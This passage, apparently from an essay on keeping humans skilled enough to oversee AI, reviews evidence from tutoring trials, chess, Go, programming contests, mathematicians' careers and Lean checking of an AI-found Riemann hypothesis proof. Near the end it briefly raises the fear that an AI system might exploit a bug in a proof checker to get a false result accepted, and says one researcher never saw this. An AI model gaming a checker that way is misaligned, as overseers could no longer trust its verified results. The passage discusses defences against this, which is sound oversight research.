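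The evidence on people already at work is harder to summarise with an average. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by David Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. AI improved the documents they drafted with it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than seniors who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than juniors who hadn't, but their scores were more often either poor or good. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

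That spread could help the optimistic case. Suppose that 10 of a firm's 100 junior lawyers would become good enough to oversee legal AI, and that access to AI raises this to 15 while an equal number fall behind. The average stays the same, but the firm has 50% more potential overseers. It can't identify those 15 from documents the juniors drafted with AI, because the AI improves everyone's drafts, so it would need to evaluate the juniors without AI.

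### Hours, weeks and years

Most of these trials lasted between an hour and a few months, and a short trial can overstate lasting harm. Liu and colleagues encouraged people to use a tool, then tested them moments after taking it away. A later post excerpted on Glessmer's blog argues that people on flat pay had more reason to finish quickly than to think hard once their help was gone. Some of the drop could therefore reflect annoyance or slow adjustment, and might disappear within the hour. People who need a skill can also go back and learn it properly. A programmer who used Trio every day would probably soon learn the concepts the quiz tested.

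Depending on the comparison, a smaller gain in skill can also look like a loss. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that people who practised with AI may do worse than people who practised alone and still be better than when they started. This happened to the chess players with the button. Many people who use a free tutor would otherwise not have studied at all, so for them the fairer comparison is with no practice.

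But short trials can also understate the harm. Desirable difficulties pay off mainly after a delay, so a same-day test may miss some of the learning lost through easy practice. Reliance can grow, as it did among the chess players, whose requests more than doubled in 12 weeks. Later material builds on earlier material, so a pupil who never learned fractions will struggle with algebra. Today's coding agents also require far less of the user than the chat assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial, whose users at least had to write questions. The researchers expect agents to cause a larger loss of learning.

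The few delayed tests suggest that some harm lasts for weeks. Besides the follow-up of the chess players, Fan reports a trial by Barcaui with 120 students. Those who studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who studied by traditional methods.

Only observational studies have followed students for years. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a working paper covered by PPC Land, David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. Six months after pupils first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam scores fell by 18% to 24%, an effect that took about two years to appear in full, according to The Decoder.

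Losses that large would matter a great deal, but the study can't establish that AI caused them. Pupils self-reported when they had started using AI, and those who used it were not a random group. A pupil who is losing interest in school may turn to AI for that reason, and their marks would have fallen anyway. The estimates depend on the assumption that the marks of users and non-users would have followed similar trends without AI.

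*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper by Rismanchian and colleagues, analyzed 3.2 million interactions with mathematics software. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily solve. They did worse on later supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones, as we would expect if they were getting answers from AI. Rismanchian told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. The change was detectable because the software had supervised tests built in. Fan found no comparable records for general-purpose chatbots, where most of this studying now takes place.

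### What reviews of the research find

Much of the research on AI in education does not establish whether AI caused the reported results. Fan cites reviews in which only a small minority of studies gave strong evidence of cause and effect. The reviews describe a short-term boost, with uncertain benefits once students face new problems alone. One analysis combining many studies of ChatGPT found an average performance gain of about 0.7 SD, but such figures can mislead if students still had AI during the test. A similar analysis of mathematics education found a gain of 0.42 SD and signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published. A review of 56 studies found that people learned best when they kept a high degree of control, but only 21% of the studies met minimum standards for statistical power, the ability to detect a real effect.

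A company that wants to train overseers with a free tutor should therefore leave most of the thinking to the learner. This may not be enough, since the Turkish pupils who got hints did no better on the test than those with no AI. To find out, the company would have to test its learners without AI some weeks after they finish, and compare them with people who learned another way.

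## Chess, Go and programming contests after machines became stronger

Chess and Go tournaments bar computers, so players are regularly tested without AI. Players have also had something close to Karpathy's perfect tutor, a cheap or free training partner stronger than any human, for about two decades in chess and since 2017 in Go. They kept competing, and by most measures the best of them play better than their predecessors did. This is the optimists' best evidence, but it is less clear how much players learned from the machines, or whether what they learned would help them oversee one.

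### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. In October 2017 programmers released Leela Zero, a strong program that anyone could download, and other such programs followed.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured how human play changed across 5.8 million moves from professional Go games between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a free program that plays far better than people, to choose a move in each position and estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the human one. The human move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's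 move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

Scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Professionals also began departing from known sequences earlier in the game. The first move that made a game different from every earlier game used to score about 0.6 points lower than other moves. After 2016 it scored almost as well, since ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and these new moves by about 1.1.

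*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier study of 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, shows more precisely when the improvement began. Players hardly improved in the 19 months after Lee's defeat, when they could only study the moves AlphaGo had played. They improved markedly once they could download a program, try any move on it, and see its reply and its estimate of who was winning. Professionals whose military service kept them from using the programs did not improve. They may also have had less time to practise, but this comparison is still the best evidence that the programs caused the gain.

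The 2020 study attributes players' improvement to being able to see the AI's reasoning. The essayist Karlsson suggests almost the opposite, that players improved by absorbing huge numbers of AI moves and bypassing reasoning. In either case, they gained more from a program they could consult at will than from watching a champion. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that younger players gained most.

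### Whether Go players understood or memorised

A professional game lasts more than 200 moves, but the 2023 study scored only the first 60 because players seemed to have learned mainly in the early game. In the 2020 data, play improved in the first 50 moves but not between moves 51 and 140.

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a blog post by the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale, suggests that professionals have memorised the openings AI plays most often but have not improved at the part of the game that decides who wins. Much of the early game consists of *joseki*, standard sequences for one corner or side that players learn by heart. In a typical tournament game, the blogger makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

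Shin and colleagues had tested for memorisation in several ways. Scores also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. By move 21, 99% of games have left all known sequences, yet scores rose between moves 21 and 50. They also rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

These tests would work better in chess, where players memorise positions of the whole board. Go players memorise one corner at a time, so a new board can consist entirely of familiar corners. tuesdaybornwhale describes a practice game in which the board position was new by move 7, but at move 36 both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Early positions also tend to offer ten or more moves of nearly equal value, so a player can depart from KataGo's first choice and still play from memory.

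The objection leaves little evidence that players understood anything, though it doesn't prove that they didn't. Memorised openings win games and count as unaided performance, but they would be less useful to an overseer, who has to judge cases that nobody has prepared for. If all overseers learned from the same system, they might also share its blind spots. There is some sign of this in professional Go. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI advanced players' knowledge while reducing its diversity.

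### Four decades of chess computers

Home chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get one until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference as a natural experiment and compared tournament players in the two regions from 1970 to 2000. Their main measure was the Elo rating, which rises with each win and falls with each loss, by an amount that depends on the opponent's strength. A novice has about 800 points and a world champion nearly 2,900.

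Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points on average. This is the total difference in a given year, not an annual gain. It would make a player rated 2,000 about 3% more likely to beat an opponent who had been their equal. People who trained with a computer probably gained more, because the researchers knew only where players lived, and the average therefore likely includes players who didn't own one. The two regions followed similar trends before 1977, and the Western advantage disappeared after 1989, as we would expect if the computers had caused it.

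Only players weaker than the best chess computer on sale gained from training with one, and those with few local chess events gained more than others. This is encouraging for free tutoring because the computers helped most where human partners were scarce. But players with access to computers became worse at exploiting their opponents' blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that people who trained with a computer saw fewer such mistakes because it doesn't lose concentration as a person does. An overseer of AI has to catch mistakes, and a tutor that rarely makes any would give little practice at this.

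In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) compared 11.6 million decisions by top players and their opponents from 1985 to 2021 with the choices of Stockfish, a free chess engine (a program that plays and analyses chess). The top players were each year's world top 20, top 20 under the age of 20 and top 20 over 65. The researchers left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level tend to know by heart, so memorised openings are less of a problem here than in the Go studies.

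The top 20 players improved gradually, mostly between the mid-1990s, when engines were becoming strong enough to be useful to them, and the early 2010s. The improvement was only around 2% between 1995 and 2010. The players' accuracy was closely correlated with the strength of the best available engine, but any two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated, and databases of past games and the internet were spreading at the same time. The best juniors improved suddenly around 1999, probably because they were still learning the game when engines, databases and the internet became widely available.

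Chess engines based on neural networks arrived in the late 2010s but did not visibly make the best players more accurate. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called one of them, AlphaZero, his "hero" and changed his style, but he was no more accurate in 2018 and 2019 than in the early 2010s. Accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic moved many tournaments online and faster games had become common. The contrast with Go may come from the size of the leap in engine strength. Go programs went from far below the best humans to far above them within a few years, while chess engines had passed the best humans by the mid-2000s, so players may have had little more to learn from a stronger one.

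### Why people kept playing

These studies measure how well people played, but an elite could improve while everyone else gave up. The evidence on participation is more limited. Gaessler and Piezunka's tournament records contain more players, and more games per player, towards 2000, but this is partly because the database's coverage improved.

More recent figures come from Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Yao counted the practice solutions users submitted up to the end of 2025. Those who entered their first rated contest between mid-2021 and 2024 averaged 79 per quarter both before and after ChatGPT's release. Earlier entrants cut back by more than 40%, but many of them had probably finished university and moved on. All these users had reached a fairly high rating or the final of a major contest, so the figures can't show how many beginners gave up.

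Professional Go still attracts money and spectators. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, played three games against KataGo for a car and a large cash prize. In *go lives* (Lantz, 2026), the Go teacher Nate Morse says that two wealthy Korean fans set up the match and hoped to repeat it every year.

People probably still compete mainly because a tournament decides which person is best, and a stronger machine doesn't change the result. Players also have public ratings that rise when they beat other people, and spectators who follow them. Karpathy's comparison with the gym fits here. Nobody has removed these incentives one at a time to see which matters most.

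These contests all depend on keeping machines out, which takes constant work. In September 2020, a 13-year-old Go professional secretly used an AI program in an online match in a tournament with $175,000 in prize money. That year Chess.com was closing more than 500 accounts a day for using a chess engine, according to Shin and colleagues. Cheating on this scale suggests that many people still badly want a high rank, and that some of them want it without doing the practice.

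Some players lost their motivation. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, told MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted in a chess forum post by towforce, 2026). But Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) reports that more women are climbing the Go rankings as AI makes good training easier to get.

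Overseers usually have no spectators or public rating, and their employers have no reason to keep machines out of the work. A chess federation that allowed engines would no longer have a contest between people, but a hospital wants the right diagnosis whether a doctor or a machine makes it. Hospitals pay wages, which few chess players earn from the game, but wages reward skill only if the employer can tell who has it.

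### Codeforces users and contests that bar AI

Programming is closer than chess to the work that overseers will check. It also makes it easier for learners to skip the practice they need, because a coding assistant can solve the problem for them, while someone sparring with a chess engine still has to choose their own moves. Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 to see whether those who seemed to practise with AI became better programmers.

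Codeforces banned AI from its rated contests in September 2024, but it can't enforce the ban because it doesn't supervise contestants. Yao therefore matched some Codeforces users to finalists of two supervised, in-person contests: the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for teams of three from the same university, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for individuals chosen by national olympiads. Both keep AI out by barring contestants' own devices and cutting off outside help. Entrants must first pass qualifying rounds that generally do the same.

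Nobody recorded which users had AI help during practice, so Yao looked for signs of it in their submissions. A programmer working alone typically submits a solution, learns that it fails, fixes it and resubmits. Someone who pastes in AI-written code often succeeds the first time, but may not understand the code well enough to fix it quickly if it fails. Yao combined three habits into one score: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer new attempts within half an hour of a failure.

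Among 5,283 users who had not reached either final, those who scored one standard deviation higher after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points. That is about 6% of the average gain of 300 points, so they still improved, but more slowly. The relationship was nearly twice as steep among those who had started competing since mid-2021. Among 1,407 users who had reached one of the finals, it was too weak to distinguish from zero.

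The relationship changed sign at the ICPC finals, but Yao used different measures there, comparing how far each finalist's habits had shifted towards the AI-like pattern since before ChatGPT with how many problems their team solved. Among 67 finalists who had started competing since mid-2021, those with a shift one standard deviation larger were on teams that solved about 0.12 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8. Chance could explain an effect that small. The difference between these finalists and those who had started before 2019 is clearer, but it weakens when Yao includes less active users.

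Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds eliminate people who let AI do their practice for them, while those who use it to get more out of their own effort reach the finals. Codeforces includes both groups, so a high score there more often means that AI has replaced practice.

This explanation fits the results, but they don't establish that AI caused any of them. The score may not measure AI use. Habits changed gradually from one group of entrants to the next, with no sudden change when ChatGPT appeared. The newest entrants differed most from the earliest on fairly hard problems, where AI was least reliable, and not at all on the easiest. Codeforces ratings also measure unaided skill imperfectly, because people can use AI in rated contests too.

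The groups differ in other ways. University teams have coaches and planned training, which could protect finalists however they use AI. Finalists were also more likely to stop practising on Codeforces and drop out of the analysis. When Yao included less active users, a high score predicted smaller gains among finalists too. A fairly small unmeasured difference between users would be enough to erase the contrast between the two groups.

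### What a test without AI can preserve

A supervised test without AI could help supply overseers by selecting people who have the skill or by giving people a reason to acquire it. Yao's results fit both explanations. The difference matters if AI has left fewer people with the skill, because a test that only selects will identify those who remain without adding to their number. Such a test would still help employers avoid appointing overseers who can't do the job.

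Competitive chess and Go suggest that tests can also motivate people, since players spend years preparing for games they must play without help. But the prospect of a test isn't always enough. The club players with a help button pressed it more and more often, even though they knew they would later face human opponents without it. Learners may need limits on help during training as well as a test at the end. An MIT committee on AI in teaching, which Yao cites, suggests allowing unrestricted AI on assignments in courses whose main assessment bars it. The chess trial suggests that some students in such courses wouldn't realize how little they had learned until the assessment.

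How often people take the test probably matters too. A chess player who keeps competing will see their rating fall if their play gets worse, while a degree or a medal stays valid however much its holder has forgotten. Yao expects medical board and bar exams to separate the two kinds of AI user as programming contests do, but many people pass such exams once, early in their careers.

A test also preserves only the skill it measures. The Western chess players who trained with computers won more games overall but became worse at punishing blunders. A radiologist who will audit AI should therefore be tested on a mix of scans that the software has judged correctly and scans it has wrongly passed as clear. An ordinary exam in reading scans might not reveal a weakness at catching the software's errors.

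### Judging an engine's move

The best chess and Go players show how much skill training has produced in humans at these games, so they offer a hard test of whether people can oversee a stronger machine. The chess engine Stockfish is rated about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen. According to Bilalić and colleagues, Carlsen would have to play it about 1,000 times to have a chance of winning once.

Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo shows roughly how large the gap is in Go. He started each game with two stones on the board, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) adds that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In the earlier matches without a handicap, AlphaGo had beaten Lee four games to one and China's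 Ke Jie three to nil.

A strong player can sometimes check an engine's move without help by working out the moves that would follow. Morse thought that Shin Jin-seo did this better than KataGo during the match. But Shin had trouble comparing the positions that resulted. Two lines of play might leave him ahead by 9 points or by 7, in completely different positions, and he couldn't reliably tell which was better. KataGo is far more accurate at this. Similarly, an overseer of AI agents might be able to confirm that each step of a plan works but not that the plan is the best one.

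Go players also defer to the machine. 羊城晚报 reports that when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, human opponents tend to assume that it has already worked out the consequences. They avoid the fight, which is often sensible but means they would probably fail to punish a real mistake.

Go enthusiasts look for complicated positions in which KataGo misjudges whether a group of stones can survive, and report them in an online forum so that its developers can train it on them. This is a kind of oversight, and a few dedicated people seem to be enough to do it. It helps that anyone can settle a disputed position by playing it out. Few questions in medicine or law have an answer that everyone can check in this way.

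The researchers who graded human moves used a stronger engine rather than their own judgment because, as Shin and colleagues point out, a program no better than the players could not have graded them reliably. Chess and Go learners get the same reliable feedback on every move. People who oversee the most capable AI system in a field have no stronger system to consult, so they could not train this way or find out afterwards how often they had been right.

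None of these studies tested whether a player and an engine together beat the engine alone. The gap in strength suggests the player would now add little. As with experts and models on doctoral-level questions, overruling the engine helps only if the player can tell when it is wrong. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo studies with KataGo every morning but plays an AI's preferred move only a little over 37% of the time. Many of his other moves are about as good. But if he overruled the engine whenever he preferred a different move, the pair would mostly play his moves and would be weaker than the engine alone.

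A person can still contribute information that the engine lacks. In the second game, Shin Jin-seo chose a complicated joseki that filled a whole corner and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse explained that KataGo evaluated it as a fight that its opponent would find hard to work out, because its design does not account for a human who has memorised the answers. Shin Jin-seo had learned those answers from KataGo. A human partner who knew the opponent's habits could probably help an engine choose between moves of equal value.

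People with an engine at hand may not try to contribute anything. tuesdaybornwhale has come across many online cheats who believe they are still choosing their own moves and learning from the game, but they usually end up playing the engine's first suggestion every time.

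## Young mathematicians and junior workers when AI does the work they trained on

Chess players train for enjoyment and rank, but most people who spend ten years learning a profession expect it to become their job. If AI takes over the work, or students believe it will, some of them will never start training. A free tutor makes training cheaper but doesn't make a career more likely to follow. Mathematics is an early test of how much job prospects affect people's willingness to train, because in 2026 AI systems began solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, while thousands of students were partway through a long training.

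### A survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026 for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). Most worked in the United States, and most named pure mathematics as their main area. 69.9% said the probability of their staying in academic mathematics had gone down "over the last couple of months".

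Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the figures for several other questions.

| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenure-track (potentially permanent) job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

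Money was only part of the reason. One respondent pointed out that a university could give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use instead of paying a postdoc $40,000 a year. But others had lost the work they enjoyed, or saw no point in starting it. One had been put off at least two projects by the thought of spending two months on a conjecture that AI might then solve in one attempt. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), what respondents most liked about mathematics was understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. AI doesn't stop anyone from understanding a field, so some of these people might carry on if somebody paid them to.

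The job market also discourages the practice that builds unaided skill. One doctoral student avoided AI, reasoning that letting it do the thinking at this stage would hurt their ability to solve problems. Other students used it, published more, and so perhaps looked better to employers. As long as hiring committees count papers, a student who avoids AI to protect their own learning is at a disadvantage.

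Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check" and warn against reading it as rigorous research. They sent it through colleagues, departmental mailing lists and group chats, so the response rate is unknown, and those most upset about AI had the most reason to reply. The main question recorded only the direction of change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one whose chance fell to 10%. People who were discouraged that autumn may also not end up leaving. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems, and well before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

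Mathematicians who leave academic mathematics may still contribute to AI oversight. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety. If a few hundred mathematicians made that move, they would greatly enlarge a small field, although this could happen only once if nobody trained to replace them.

### Computing students and junior programmers

Students in computing were already acting on similar fears by 2025. In a survey by the Computing Research Association that autumn, 62% of university computing departments reported that undergraduate enrolment had fallen. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that computer science enrolment across the University of California fell by 6% in 2025, after a 3% fall the year before. The exception was the San Diego campus, which had just opened a degree in AI. So some students were probably switching subjects within computing rather than leaving it, and a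 student of AI is at least as likely to become an overseer of AI as a student of ordinary software engineering.

These students had reason to worry about jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analysed records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people that age fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it.

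Economists disagree about whether AI was the cause. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, American interest rates had been rising since March, technology companies were ending a hiring boom that began in the pandemic, and advertisements for software jobs were already falling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of a firm-wide hiring freeze. They also found a similar pattern after leaving out technology companies. But a firm that had hired too many young programmers in 2021 might cut back on programmers in particular, and this would look like an effect of AI in the comparison.

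Studies of whole economies have found much smaller effects. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Beginners could still be affected, because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce and a survey of people who already have jobs will tend to miss those whom nobody hired. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found that junior employment fell at American firms that had started to adopt generative AI, compared with firms that had not, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. The adopters may have differed from the other firms in other ways.

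All of these data end in 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. On balance, the evidence suggests that AI had begun to reduce junior hiring in a few occupations, though its effect is still hard to separate from that of the end of the technology boom. Hiring that fell with the business cycle should recover, but a 23-year-old who doesn't get a first job loses the same years of practice whatever the cause.

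### Radiology after its predicted end

Predictions that AI will end a profession can also be badly wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. In *The algorithm will see you now* (Works in Progress, 2025), Deena Mousa reports that American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015, and hospitals had trouble filling vacancies.

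Mousa gives several reasons. Most of the software detected one or a few conditions, and it often did worse in ordinary hospitals than in tests. Regulators and insurers were reluctant to let it work without a doctor. Radiologists also spend much of their time on tasks other than reading scans, such as talking to patients and colleagues. And when scans become quicker to read, hospitals order more of them.

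Young doctors could see vacancies and high pay, and they kept choosing radiology despite Hinton's prediction. That is encouraging for the supply of overseers, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The software did only part of the job, and the rules kept a doctor involved. Public money pays for much of American hospital training, so hospitals can afford to take on trainees even if their routine work is worth little. Young mathematicians have no comparable protection, because AI can now do the work their profession rewards most and no law requires a person to do it.

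### How an apprenticeship stops paying for itself

Most employers have no public money for training, and juniors rarely pay for it in cash, so they do routine work in exchange. In *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2017), the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo modelled this exchange between an expert and a novice who can't afford to buy the expert's knowledge. The novice works for less than the work is worth, and the expert teaches in return. The expert has to get this underpaid work before the training ends, because a fully trained novice can leave.

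A hypothetical example shows how AI can make training juniors unprofitable. A junior lawyer's contract reviews are worth $90,000 a year to a firm. The firm pays the junior $60,000 and spends another $25,000 on senior lawyers' teaching time, so it comes out $5,000 ahead. Then AI makes reviews so cheap that the junior's are worth only $50,000, and the firm loses $35,000 a year on each junior. It would break even if the junior accepted a salary of $25,000, but few people could live on that.

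The firm and the junior might still both gain from the training in the long run. If it raises the junior's later earnings by $500,000, the junior should be willing to borrow to get through the years of low pay, but banks rarely lend against a skill the borrower hasn't learned yet. The firm could accept a loss now and profit from the trained lawyer later, but a rival could hire that lawyer away with a higher salary. Society also gains when one more person can tell whether a legal AI system is giving bad advice, but neither the firm nor the junior receives that benefit, so neither takes it into account.

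If a free AI tutor took over four fifths of the teaching, the cost of training a junior would fall from $25,000 to $5,000, and the firm could afford to pay the junior $45,000 instead of $25,000. That is still $15,000 less than the old salary. In this example, free tutoring saves less than the junior's work has lost in value, and somebody would have to pay the difference.

Junior workers' training can get worse even if firms keep hiring them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each generation of novices becomes the next generation of experts. Novices learn tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down) by working beside an expert. No contract can guarantee that the expert will pass this knowledge on, because nobody can verify that it happened. In the model, only the most knowledgeable experts run production,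 and each teaches several novices at once, so the best methods spread and the economy grows.

Suppose an excellent surgeon trains six novices and a mediocre one trains two. The excellent surgeon's hospital then replaces four of its novices with machines, and those four go to train with the mediocre surgeon. All eight novices still have jobs, and output has risen. But only two now learn the best methods, instead of six, so the next generation will have fewer excellent surgeons to learn from. Ide shows that automating entry-level work can in this way reduce long-term growth and welfare without reducing entry-level employment. Employment records like ADP's would not show this loss.

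The model also allows for the opposite result, because technology that lets the best experts work with more novices speeds up the spread of knowledge. An AI tutor might give experts time for more novices by handling the routine questions they now answer. But the tutor would be a poor replacement for the expert if nobody has written down the knowledge that matters. Ide's argument is theoretical, and the size of either effect will depend on how firms rearrange their staff.

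One mathematician in the survey had gone through such an apprenticeship. An older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations that extended a previous result. The respondent did them, which led to a first paper and a mentor throughout the doctorate. AI could now do those calculations easily, but the respondent advised giving such projects to doctoral students anyway. Universities can do this more easily than law firms because they also employ doctoral students to teach undergraduates. DeepTech expects this demand for teaching to protect today's students and postdocs for a few years.

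### What Lean settled about the Riemann hypothesis

When people worry about losing experts, mathematicians reply that computers can now do much of the checking. The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof with Claude and made it public on 20 November 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that no explanatory paper came with it and that a written version would run to 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

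Instead, Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof has to include even the steps that a human proof leaves for an expert reader to supply, so it is very long, but the checker needs no insight into the subject.

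The checking took about a day. By that evening, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had compiled all 175,187 files without errors and passed the full proof through two independent checkers. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two more programs had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

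In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes repeating the main checks at the University of Waterloo and searching the files for hidden assumptions. The theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, another team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

The checks were a real substitute for expertise, because nobody had to trust Claude or Anthropic and the people who ran them did not have to understand the proof. An overseer in the same position could accept work far beyond their own ability. Ordinary papers have no such protection. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that, of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, three without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

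### What people still had to read

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what was intended. Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that version would compile, so the mistake would be noticed. A statement that was accidentally too easy would be more dangerous, because an AI system could prove it and every check would pass.

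For the Riemann hypothesis, people had only twenty-odd lines of theorem statements to read, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. The line for the hypothesis itself was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The lines for a more general version were new, and Rubinstein published an explanation of why they express it correctly. Most mathematicians who know Lean could follow the explanation in an afternoon.

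Other statements are much harder to check. The Xena blog describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, whose statement alone relies on over 10,000 lines of code that Mathlib does not contain. The company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. Few people know both Lean and that branch of algebra well enough to try.

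People also skip this reading when it would be easy. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, around 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" beside a paper to mean that Lean had checked its main theorem would be wrong about one time in eight.

Someone also has to make sure that the checkers work. In 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in them, and some people feared that one might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI system try this unprompted, but wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result, and finished it just in time for the Riemann hypothesis. This supports the optimists' point that very few experts can be enough, since anyone can now run that checker on any Lean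 proof. It also suggests how much can depend on one person having the skill and some free time, since Breitner began experimenting with such ideas while on leave.

Checking proofs with Lean works only for claims that someone can state exactly. It could extend to some software, if people can write down precisely what a program must and must not do. The overseer's job would then be to read that specification. Lean can't help a radiologist who audits AI, because nobody can state "this patient does not have cancer" formally and prove it from axioms.

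### Jobs in understanding proofs

Nobody yet understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the way mathematicians usually want to. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the draft of 22 November still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that something people can't understand should not count as a proof. An overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore that objection, but it matters more for training, because students learn to state theorems and judge definitions from mathematics that people have understood.

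Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wants the profession to give less credit for finding proofs and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining them, refereeing them and finding their best form. That would create paid work similar to overseeing AI. But when Brandenberger and colleagues asked young mathematicians whether they would still want the career if proof digestion became its main creative task, more than half said no, according to DeepTech. Some doubted that anyone would fund it, or expected AI to take it over too. Several professors had already asked one respondent to check AI-generated proofs, which the respondent found insulting because it reduced a collaborator to a "machine checker".

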